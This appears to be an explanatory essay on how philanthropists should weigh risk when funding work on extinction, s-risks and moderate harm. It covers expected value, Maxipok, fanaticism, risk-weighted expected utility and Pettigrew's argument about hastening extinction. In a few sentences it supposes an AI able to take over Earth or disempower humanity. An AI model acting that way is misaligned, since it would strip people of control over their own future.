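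The economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both rank risky prospects by expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility. The requirement to respect unanimous preferences is compelling. Suppose a disaster threatens 1,000 people. One project has a 1% chance of saving all of them, and another would certainly save nine, picked by lottery. Each person has a 1% chance of rescue under the first project and a 0.9% chance under the second. All 1,000 therefore prefer the first, and a donor who funds the second overrules everyone the money could help.

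The disaster example doesn't assume that people must follow expected utility in their own lives, which a critic can deny. Extinction is a bigger problem for the argument because most of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival will never exist if humanity dies out, so they don't have two prospects to compare. The argument therefore supports expected value more strongly for moderate harm, where mostly the same people exist either way.

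Snowden's *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when their choices affect others. On this view, Sheila may choose the safe site for her own birthday out of caution, but a donor may not choose a charity for that reason. His earlier paper, *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason...* (2015), makes one exception. Donors who would be discouraged by a failure may have reason to choose safer options for a while, so that they keep giving.

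Many people have the opposite intuition and expect a trustee to take fewer risks with a client's savings than with the trustee's own. Snowden could answer that losing one's savings usually hurts more than doubling them helps, so expected welfare already recommends caution. That answer doesn't work when the quantity at stake is welfare itself, and then the disagreement is hard to resolve by argument.

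### Maxipok

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes Maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to do the most good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If the flourishing and mediocre futures both count as OK, agenda A raises that probability by 0.99 points, B by 0.1 points and C by nothing. Under Maxipok, A is therefore about ten times as good as B, and C is worthless, although the expected gains of all three are within 20% of one another. Maxipok also treats extinction and astronomical suffering as equally bad failures, so making the suffering ten times worse wouldn't change the ranking.

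In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against using Maxipok to set priorities. They imagine that terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. With the government, the world can expect 95% of the value of a free future, compared with 99% without it. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the government, because it lowers the risk of extinction.

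MacAskill and Assadi split the expected gain from an action into existential impact and trajectory impact. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with catastrophe worth zero. If an action changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, its existential impact is (P₁ − P₀)K₀ and its trajectory impact is P₁(K₁ − K₀). If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, all of A's 0.607 is existential impact and all of C's 0.49 is trajectory impact.

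Ignoring trajectory impact makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing anyone does can produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. One reason to believe it is that any decent civilisation might eventually work out what is best and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could take steps never to find out.

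Another possible reason is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would come close to. But badness doesn't seem to have a matching lower limit, which could weaken the case for preventing extinction. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If a pleasant civilisation in one solar system were close to the upper limit, even a one in 10²² chance of someone filling all those systems with suffering could make survival bad in expectation.

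Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than nearly any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. Even if the best use is that much better, they think different groups may divide up space, with some using their share well and others badly. The total value would then depend on how much each group got, and could fall anywhere between the extremes.

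Dichotomy excludes outcomes like the mediocre future in the running example, which is worth 40. If that future were worth 1 instead, and C improved it in the same proportion, C's gain would drop from 0.49 to about 0.01, while A's would drop only to 0.39. But B would then come first, at 0.50, because the example still includes a future far worse than extinction. An all-or-nothing view of the future therefore favours A only if it also rules out outcomes worse than extinction.

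If Dichotomy is false, work that improves the futures in which humanity survives can compete with work on extinction. MacAskill and Assadi suggest influencing the legal rights of digital minds, the rules for dividing up space and the institutions that govern advanced AI, all of which might become permanent. Much of agenda C won't have such lasting effects, because society repairs most moderate harm within years. A safeguard against AI fraud, for example, has little effect on the distant future unless it also changes something lasting, such as who holds power when advanced AI arrives.

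Critics object that MacAskill and Assadi attacked a stricter principle than Bostrom's, which is a rule of thumb. Such a rule can give the wrong answer about world government and still guide most decisions better than the alternatives. Critics also suggest a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most permanent mistakes would destroy over 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes themselves. If space ends up divided among a vast number of groups, their differences may average out, and extinction before the division would again be the main thing to prevent. Rival governments would also probably find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values to make permanent.

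A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, complains that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI down might reduce it, but so might continuing in the hope of solving alignment before less careful developers build something dangerous. This is a real difficulty, but it applies to expected value as much as to Maxipok.

### What survival is worth

A's gain depends on how valuable surviving futures are, and the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who fear extinction most tend to overestimate this. *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected total value is v/r, including this century's. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its expected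 gain is f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20%, 2% or any other level, and eliminating it is worth one century. That is a lot but not astronomical, because people saved from today's danger soon face the next one. At a risk of 20% per century, they last only about four centuries on average.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If value grows linearly from century to century, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5 centuries, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth 50. Faster growth widens the gap. Removing one danger is therefore worth less if the world is very dangerous, unless the high overall danger is temporary.

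The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which existential risk will be much lower. Thorstad's figures show how much the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk depends on whether this is true. They assume a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and are given in centuries of human life at today's value.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
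|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The large expected values depend on both a short dangerous period and a very safe world afterwards. Thorstad doubts that wiser institutions, more spending on safety or settlements on other planets will bring these about soon enough. An AI capable of taking over the Earth could probably take over a colony on Mars too. He leaves aside the possibility that matters most to alignment researchers, which is that aligned AI will end the danger.

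*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) examines that possibility and lists 18 premises it might need. For example, aligned AI must be able to deal with other threats, such as engineered pandemics, and must keep them under control indefinitely. Bernard thinks it reasonable to give the scenario a low probability, perhaps under 1%, though he also quotes a researcher who puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50%. If the 18 premises were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 15% if each were 90% likely, and 0.6% if each were 75% likely. These figures aren't forecasts, because the premises surely aren't independent and Bernard doesn't claim that every one is necessary.

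However, an unlikely case can account for most of an agenda's expected value. Suppose a funder gives a 1% chance to the case worth 160 centuries and a 99% chance to a case worth 0.1 centuries. The expected value is about 1.7 centuries, of which 1.6 come from the unlikely case.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) examines published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. The 10¹⁶ lives are spread over a billion years, so humanity must survive that long for all of them to exist. For even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century would have to fall to about two in a million. Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

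Another mistake is to ignore risks that a project doesn't address. Thorstad reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that would cut biological risks by 1%. Their most favourable model gave a cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health charities is about $100.

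Estimates of the future population may also be far too high. One common estimate is about 5 × 10¹⁶ lives, based on a population of ten billion on Earth for 500 million years. Thorstad cites demographic projections in which birth rates stay below replacement and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. He leaves out digital minds, which could change this calculation enormously. They also matter to agenda B, since many s-risk scenarios involve vast numbers of them.

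These corrections affect some agendas more than others. Suppose later dangers halve the value of all surviving futures in the running example, good and bad. A's gain falls to 0.30 and B's to 0.27. If C's benefits come in the next few decades, its gain stays at 0.49 and it ranks first. But a regime that causes astronomical suffering might be unusually good at protecting itself. If the suffering stayed at −500 while the other futures lost half their value, B would gain 0.52 and rank first.

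### Tiny probabilities of vast value

A fourth agenda with a one in a billion chance of creating a future worth 10¹² units would have an expected gain of 1,000, more than 1,600 times A's. Anyone who finds that suspicious can lower the probability, but someone else can then offset the change by assuming a more valuable future. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines Fanaticism as the view that, however small the probability and however good the safe alternative, some finite prize is big enough to make the gamble better.

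Wilkinson's main example is a donor with $2,000. The money could be spent in a way that is certain to save one person from malaria. It could also fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Most people find it absurd to choose the research on that basis, and Wilkinson admits that he finds it counterintuitive too.

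He doesn't think intuition settles the matter, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. Jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. He also argues that rejecting Fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it.

One argument uses a series of trades, each of which gives up a hundredth of one's remaining chance of success for a prize ten times as large. Each trade looks good, but after about 2,300 of them the chance of success is below one in ten billion. Anyone who wants to stop before then has to refuse a trade that looks just like the one before it. *Summary*, an outline of Wilkinson's paper, explains that this refusal would be strange because it could mean preferring a tiny prize to an astronomical one that is almost as likely.

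Wilkinson's other objections concern things the donor can't affect. Suppose a donor avoids Fanaticism by putting a ceiling on how much total value can count. How much another happy life counts then depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling, which depends on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. The donor would have to consult an Egyptologist before choosing a charity. In some cases the donor would reject the gamble before hearing the Egyptologist's answer, despite knowing that they would accept it after hearing any answer.

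These problems are serious, but they don't make the positronium research any easier to accept. Expected value can also be undefined when prizes are extreme. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) considers the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value would be the infinite sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Adding the terms in a different order can produce any total, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that the future of humanity plausibly has the same problem. If so, plain expected value can't rank any two options, including A and B, though he thinks a stronger version of the rule could.

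### When background uncertainty favours the gamble

Tarsney offers a way to keep most of the rule's ordinary advice without the fanaticism. He begins with stochastic dominance, in which one option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. B and C both dominate making no grant, but A doesn't because it raises the chance of astronomical suffering from 1% to 1.011%.

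That seems too weak a test to settle many choices. But a donor who cares about the total value in the world has to add a project's results to the value of everything else, which nobody knows. Suppose one project certainly adds 1 unit and another has a 50% chance of adding 3. Neither dominates on its own. Now suppose this background value is centred on zero, and its probability density falls by 10% with each further unit in either direction. The chance that the total is at least zero is 55% with the safe project and about 57% with the gamble. The gamble also has a higher chance of reaching every other total, so it dominates. Even a very cautious donor who cares only about the total should then take it.

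But with this background, a gamble with less than a 10% chance of success can never dominate the certain unit, no matter how large the prize, because it leaves a higher chance of an extremely bad total than the certain unit does. If the density fell by only 1% per unit, the limit would be 1%. Tarsney can therefore require donors to take many ordinary gambles while allowing them to decline the positronium research.

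The background has to be very uncertain compared with what the donor can change, and extreme values have to be fairly likely. An ordinary bell curve isn't enough, however wide, because its tails thin out too fast. These conditions may well hold for a small project. They are much harder to meet for extinction, because the whole human future is at stake. The background would then be whatever value exists elsewhere or in the past, and the donor would need to be even more uncertain about that.

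The background must also be independent of whether the project succeeds. Suppose the gamble pays off only when the background is above zero. The chance of a total of at least zero is then 50% with the gamble and 55% with the safe project, so the gamble no longer dominates. Alignment research may well be like this, because it's more likely to succeed if alignment is fairly easy, and in that case the future was probably going well anyway. A funder who wants to use Tarsney's result has to separate out the uncertainty that is independent of the project and check that it's wide enough on its own.

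### Hits-based giving

Funders who maximise expected value often practise hits-based giving. They expect most of their grants to fail and hope a few large successes will make up for the rest, as venture capitalists do with start-ups. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Risk aversion* lists similar consequences of maximising expected value for individuals, such as choosing risky careers or giving everything to one charity.

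Such a funder must tolerate long runs of failure. If twenty independent grants each have a 5% chance of success, all of them will fail 36% of the time, and if the true chance is only 1%, that rises to 82%. A record with no successes is therefore only weak evidence that the estimates were wrong, so a funder with bad judgement can easily carry on for years. Even successes may be invisible in work on preventing extinction. Intermediate results, such as whether other researchers adopt a method, are usually better evidence than the final outcome.

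False precision is a common error in these calculations. Every input behind the gains of 0.607 and 0.540 is a guess. Suppose a funder thinks agenda A is equally likely to lower extinction risk by 0.05, 0.5 or 5 points. The middle guess gives a gain of 0.30 and puts A last. The average, 1.85 points, gives a gain of 1.12 and puts A far ahead. An expected-value calculation uses the average, but about 90% of that average comes from the 5-point estimate. A funder should write down the range and examine the reasons for the 5-point estimate. Some philosophers refuse to reduce such a range to one probability.

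Ranking projects by estimated value can also favor the most overestimated project over the best one. Suppose twenty projects each have a true value of 0.5, and the estimates are right on average but typically off by about 0.2. The highest estimate will usually be near 0.87, so a funder who picks that project will be disappointed even though nobody was biased. The effect is strongest where there is little evidence, which gives speculative work on extinction and s-risks an unfair advantage over work on moderate harm.

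The remedy is to move each estimate towards what similar projects usually achieve, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. If projects of this kind are typically worth 0.5, give or take 0.1, an estimate of 0.87 with a typical error of 0.2 should fall to about 0.57. An estimate of 0.70 with a typical error of 0.05 should fall only to 0.66, so that project ranks higher.

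## Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Moving shaky estimates towards the average improves the inputs to an expected-value calculation. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) instead changes the rule for combining those inputs. It gives the lowest-ranked outcomes more weight than their probabilities would, and the highest-ranked outcomes less.

The method is easiest to follow if we first calculate ordinary expected value in steps. Start with the value of the worst outcome, since the funder is certain to do at least that well. Add the improvement from the worst outcome to the next one up, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well, and carry on to the best outcome. REU follows the same steps, but it first puts each probability through a risk function, r. For four outcomes worth u₁ (the worst) to u₄ (the best), the formula is:

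REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + r(p₄) × (u₄ − u₃)

Here p₂ is the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or better, p₃ the probability of getting the third-worst or better, and p₄ the probability of getting the best. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, REU equals expected value. A convenient risk-averse choice is r(p) = pᵏ, with k above 1. With k = 2, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so Sheila the birdwatcher would choose a guaranteed 26 species over a 50% chance of 100.

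In the running example, the world without a grant is worth 54.6 by expected value. With r(p) = p² it is worth −500 + 0.99² × 500 + 0.89² × 40 + 0.40² × 60, or about 31.3. The same calculation in terms of weights looks like this:

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Weight when r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +100 | 40% | 16.0% |
| Mediocre future | +40 | 49% | 63.2% |
| Extinction | 0 | 10% | 18.8% |
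| Astronomical suffering | −500 | 1% | 2.0% |

The weight of astronomical suffering doubles, and extinction gets nearly twice its probability too. Flourishing loses more than half of its weight. The agendas then gain the following amounts:

| k | Certain species Sheila would swap for an even chance of 100 | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 50 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
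| 1.5 | 35 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 0.63 |

B overtakes A between k = 1.26 and k = 1.27. That is mild risk aversion, since at that level Sheila would still choose the gamble over a guaranteed 41 species. A and B were already close in this example, so a little risk aversion was enough to reverse their order. A funder with different guesses might have to be much more risk-averse for the order to change.

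A is well worth funding at every level in the table. It does more harm than good only when k is above about 20, and at k = 20 Sheila would choose one species for certain over an even chance of a million. Near misses are a more realistic threat to A. With k = 2, A does more harm than good if more than about 9% of the averted extinctions end in astronomical suffering, compared with 12% under expected value.

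### When risk aversion favours work on extinction

Suppose a funder leaves astronomical suffering out of the example and moves its 1% probability to the mediocre future, raising that to 50%. Extinction is then the worst outcome. By expected value, A gains 0.67 and C gains 0.50, so A is 1.33 times as good. With k = 2, A gains 0.94 and C gains 0.65, so A is 1.44 times as good.

Risk aversion strengthens the case for preventing extinction when extinction is the worst outcome considered. If a worse outcome has a serious probability, much of the extra weight goes to that outcome instead. Two funders with the same risk function can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one of them thinks a future of astronomical suffering is too unlikely to include.

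### The choices that motivate the rule

The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which people's usual preferences are hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, presents them as a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first choice, the options are $1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they are an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. People tend to take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

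In both cases, moving to the riskier option means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. The other 89 tickets pay the same either way. Someone who maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent must therefore take the riskier option both times or neither time, however much they value the extra money.

REU allows the common pattern. Let $1 million be worth 1 unit and $5 million worth 2, with r(p) = p². The certain million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the person takes the certain million. In the other choice, the chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and the chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, so the person chooses the chance of $5 million. The extra 1% chance of nothing matters much more when the alternative is a sure thing than when nothing is the likely result anyway.

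Describing the outcomes more fully can also explain the choices. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. Expected utility theory can account for this by giving the regretful outcome a lower value. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak denies that expected utility can capture the preferences of people who follow her rule. She was answering Rachael Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, who had both argued that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. Pettigrew has since changed his mind, and in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) he agrees with Buchak that a rational person may be anything from extremely risk-averse to extremely fond of risk.

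The Allais choices are good evidence about how people choose but weaker evidence about how a foundation *should* choose, particularly when the stakes are other people's lives and the foundation will feel no regret on their behalf. A funder who uses REU must also accept violating the sure-thing principle, as the common Allais choices do.

### Insurance, a steady gain and a lottery ticket

Buchak has applied the rule to charities. She imagines a world with a small chance of a very bad event, worth −100, and a small chance of a very good one, worth +100. In the ordinary case, where neither happens, the world is worth 0. A donor can add one unit of expected value in three ways. *Existential insurance* moves one percentage point of probability from the very bad event to the ordinary case. An *existential lottery ticket* moves one percentage point from the ordinary case to the very good event.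 A *steady increase* makes the ordinary case slightly better.

If the very bad and very good events each have a 5% chance and r(p) = p², the insurance is worth 1.91 units, the steady increase 1.00 and the lottery ticket 0.11. Every risk-averse donor ranks them in that order and every risk-seeking donor ranks them in the reverse order, so neither puts the steady increase first.

If poverty relief and insurance against extinction do the same amount of good on average, a donor who prefers poverty relief must have a reason other than giving extra weight to bad outcomes. For example, the donor might dislike uncertain probabilities, a motive Buchak also discusses, or want their own gift to achieve something.

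In the running example, B is insurance, C is a steady gain, and A is a mixture. At k = 2, A gains 0.71 units by making it more likely that the future is at least mediocre, which works like insurance against the second-worst outcome. It gains another 0.21 by making flourishing more likely and loses 0.11 by making astronomical suffering slightly more likely.

Whether other projects are more like insurance or a lottery ticket depends on which futures they change. Legal protection for digital minds is insurance if it prevents them from suffering in enormous numbers, but closer to a lottery ticket if it turns an already good civilisation into an excellent one. A risk-averse funder should value these two effects very differently, even if a grant proposal describes both as improving the long-term future.

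### Pettigrew's challenge

Pettigrew's model of giving to reduce extinction risk has a darker result than the running example. He imagines a donor who can give to the Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction less likely, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity, or do nothing. The model's unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure.

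| Future | Value | Probability without a gift |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Both of the extreme long futures have 10 billion people living for a billion years. In the miserable one, a small oligarchy might enslave most of them.

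A gift to either charity shifts the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities change in proportion. Pettigrew writes 1 in 10,000 in both the draft and the published paper, but the formula uses 1 in 100,000. The formula must be right, because only that figure produces the reported expected gain of about a billion units for the Happy Future Fund.

By expected value, the Happy Future Fund ranks first and the Quiet End Foundation last. Pettigrew finds that the order reverses for a donor whose k is above 1.5, with hastening extinction first, doing nothing second, and preventing extinction last, though on his figures the switch happens at about k = 1.41.

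The reversal depends on how REU treats rare outcomes. At k = 1.5, the weight of the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the long miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, even though it is only a hundredth as likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so the donor gives more weight to the harm than to the benefit.

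Pettigrew tests the model by changing its inputs. The result holds when the chance of extinction is 1 in 50 or 1 in 6, and when the charities shift that chance by much more or much less. Counting animals and artificial minds doesn't help the Happy Future Fund either, because a long future could contain vast numbers of them in misery. The extra value of art and science would restore the original order only if it made the best future worth about 2.5 times as much at k = 1.5, and about eight times as much at k = 1.6.

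Another test assumes that both charities spend part of the gift on improving whatever future there is. In effect, this doubles the chance of the long happy future and divides the chance of the long miserable one by some number n. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund comes out ahead even when n is small. At k = 1.7, n must be nearly 5, and at k = 2, even n = 9 isn't enough.

The model is much more sensitive to the chance of the miserable future, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that chance were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, preventing extinction would come first at any plausible k. Even the mediocre future, worth 10¹¹, would then be enough to make survival worthwhile.

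The mediocre future also explains why agenda A does more good than harm even under strong risk aversion. In the running example, this future is worth 40% as much as flourishing and has a probability of about one half. In Pettigrew's model, the mediocre future is worth a hundred-millionth as much as the best one. If it were worth 0 in the running example, A would do more harm than good above about k = 3.3, instead of above 20. Someone who believes that nearly all futures are wonderful, worthless or terrible therefore has much more reason to take Pettigrew's result seriously than someone who expects a wide range of decent futures.

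Pettigrew offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism, the view that shaping the long-term future is the most urgent priority. He remains agnostic about what to conclude and doesn't recommend giving to the Quiet End Foundation. Many readers will think that an argument for giving to it must have a mistaken premise, but they still have to identify which one.

### Choosing for people who may dislike risk

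A risk-neutral donor could reply that Pettigrew's result is a problem only for risk-averse people. Buchak's Risk Principle offers an argument against this reply. Under this principle, when we decide on behalf of someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. We know very little about future people's attitudes to risk, so on this view decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. Buchak used the argument to support strong action on climate change.

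Mogensen reports that she thinks caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. For a risk function of the form used here, that means k is about 2.58, and Sheila would accept 17 species for certain in place of an even chance of 100. At that value of k, B gains 1.36 in the running example and A gains 0.88.

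Pettigrew supports a weaker version of the principle with a story about eight hikers roped together. Their leader has reached a stretch where her fall would pull everyone down and injure them badly. She can't consult the others, but she knows them well. All eight value the summit and fear injury to the same degree, but five would accept the risk and three would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that the more risk-averse members of a group should get more weight than their numbers alone would give them.

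He doesn't think they should always win. A government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens think the danger too great. We may accept a gamble for an acquaintance if there is only a one in a million chance that they would refuse it. The principle also applies only where somebody could be harmed, so it doesn't stop anyone from choosing a holiday that will be either good or wonderful over one that will certainly be very good.

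Despite these limits, the argument applies widely, because most people seem to be fairly risk-averse and future people probably will be too. A risk-neutral donor who chooses on their behalf would then need to use a risk-averse rule, which might favour the Quiet End Foundation.

### Why the argument from other people's attitudes fails

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, ask why a donor should defer to other people's attitudes to risk. If those attitudes are only personal judgements about how to pursue one's goals, and don't reflect what is in a person's interest, a donor who wants to benefit people has little reason to copy them, unless the donor is acting as their elected representative or legal proxy.

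If the attitudes do reflect people's interests, there is a different problem. Imagine that two people, Ann and Bob, both have Allais preferences. A policymaker has to choose between two policies:

| Chance | Policy 1: Ann | Policy 1: Bob | Policy 2: Ann | Policy 2: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Small benefit | Large benefit | Large benefit | Small benefit |
| 1% | Small benefit | Nothing | Nothing | Small benefit |
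| 98% | Small benefit | Nothing | Small benefit | Nothing |

Ann prefers Policy 1 because it guarantees her something. Bob will probably get nothing either way, so he prefers the 1% chance of the large benefit under Policy 1 to the 2% chance of the small one under Policy 2. But in every row the two policies provide the same benefits and differ at most in who gets which. An impartial policymaker should think them equally good, and it would be hard to justify charging a third party even a small sum to get Policy 1. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk probably don't reflect people's interests, at least if Buchak is right about which attitudes are rational. They accept that someone could reject one of the other assumptions instead.

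They also suggest that the leader of the hikers may have to turn back because going on would expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explanation fits other cases well. A doctor may carry out a risky but promising operation on a patient who agrees to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude toward risk. A raffle ticket is an acceptable present even if the recipient might have preferred the cash. Pettigrew has to add an exception for harmless gambles to get the raffle right, but an explanation based on harm doesn't need one.

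A further difficulty is that the donor's choice affects which people will exist in the future. Suppose someone can have a child now or in ten years. The child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to hate risk. The child born later would certainly have a fairly satisfying life, and would grow up to love risk. If the parent has the child now, the parent should have waited by that child's standards. If the parent waits, the parent should have taken the gamble by the later child's standards, so either choice turns out to be wrong by the standards of the child who is born.

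One possible fix is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if the parent chose it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this has odd results too. Suppose a couple can raise a child in a suburb or a city. The odds of a happy life are the same in both, and life in the suburb is slightly better whatever happens, but growing up in the city would make the child fond of risk. The city child would then rate the city gamble higher than the suburban child would rate the suburban one. Under this rule, the couple should choose the city even though every outcome there is slightly worse.

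Pettigrew anticipates part of this, saying that the donor should avoid a gamble if every population that might result would, on its own, give the donor reason to avoid it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will often hold. It does seem a lot to assume over a billion years and with digital minds whose designers could presumably choose their attitudes.

### Whose welfare to combine first

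Another objection to the principle, from Mogensen, concerns how it should apply to a group. One method, which Pettigrew uses, is to add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply a risk function to the totals. Pettigrew's function combines the group's attitudes to risk. The other method is to evaluate each person's gamble by that person's own standards and then add up the results.

In a case like Ann and Bob's, the policies are equal if we add up totals, but Policy 1 is better if we start with each person, because both of them prefer it. Mogensen argues that if the reason for caution is respect for people's own attitudes, a donor has to start with each person. A policymaker who chose Policy 2 could hardly tell Ann and Bob that the choice respected their shared attitude to risk, since the totals are equal under any attitude.

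Pettigrew replies that the donor needs to justify only the choice of risk function to the people affected. On his view, the values come from ethics and the probabilities from the evidence, so nobody is entitled to a say in them. Once the donor has picked a function that reflects people's attitudes, the donor can run the calculation on totals. Mogensen answers that a donor who cares only about good results has no reason to consult anyone about the risk function. The duty to consult must come from respect for persons, and he finds it implausible that such respect would let the donor overrule what both people want.

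A donor can't start by calculating how good a gamble is for each person if some of those people might never exist. The calculation needs a person's level of welfare in every outcome, and people have no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. Assigning them zero would make the calculation possible, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who don't exist have a level of welfare, any more than they have a height. Counting only the people who are certain to exist avoids the problem, but leaves out nearly everyone whose life depends on whether humanity survives.

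A more elaborate repair is to calculate how good the gamble is for each member of a possible population, assuming that population exists, and add up the results. The risk function is then applied across populations. Mogensen tests this with an example from Timothy Luke Williamson in which three cases are equally likely and everyone has the risk function r(p) = p².

| Case | Gamble G | Gamble H |
|---|---|---|
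| 1 | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 |
| 2 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 |
| 3 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10, Csaba 1 |

H is the same as G except that it adds Csaba in case 3. In G, each case has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, so the gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. In H, cases 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the method first evaluates each person's prospects across those two cases. An even chance of 10 is worth 2.5 each to Afryea and Beom-seok, and an even chance of 1 is worth 0.25 to Csaba. These sum to 5.25, so H is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. The method therefore ranks H well below G, even though the only change was to add a person with a life worth living.

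Unless someone finds a method that works, respect for other people's attitudes gives a risk-neutral funder no clear reason to adopt a cautious rule for decisions about human survival. But these objections don't apply to a funder's own risk aversion. A funder who would choose 35 species for certain over the gamble, and sees no reason to treat philanthropy differently, still has to answer Pettigrew's first result.

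### Better futures instead of no future

The best answer is that funding the Quiet End Foundation is a very poor way to prevent a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a donor could instead work directly on the causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism. At every level of risk aversion, a given reduction in the chance of the miserable future is better if it makes the good and middling futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely.

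In the running example, B lowers the chance of astronomical suffering by 0.1 percentage points. Achieving the same reduction by hastening extinction would require raising the chance of extinction by 9 points, from 10% to 19%, because only one-ninetieth of the probability taken from the surviving futures comes from astronomical suffering. At k = 2, B gains 1.06 units, while the added risk of extinction loses about 6.9.

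Pettigrew's own figures also support direct work. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation removes only about a hundred-thousandth of the risk of a long miserable future. Any project that directly reduced that risk by as much, without making extinction more likely, would be better. Such a project might be hard to find, but it would need to reduce the risk only very slightly.

Trying to hasten extinction could easily make a miserable future more likely. A peaceful extinction would require everyone on Earth to stop having children. Even Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, has accepted that this won't happen, because it would take complete compliance and no accidents. Other routes that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh consider include engineered weapons, runaway climate change and reckless AI development. Each could leave survivors in a poorer and more violent world, or under the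 control of an AI system that had disempowered humanity without killing it. Such attempts would probably also involve violence against people alive now.

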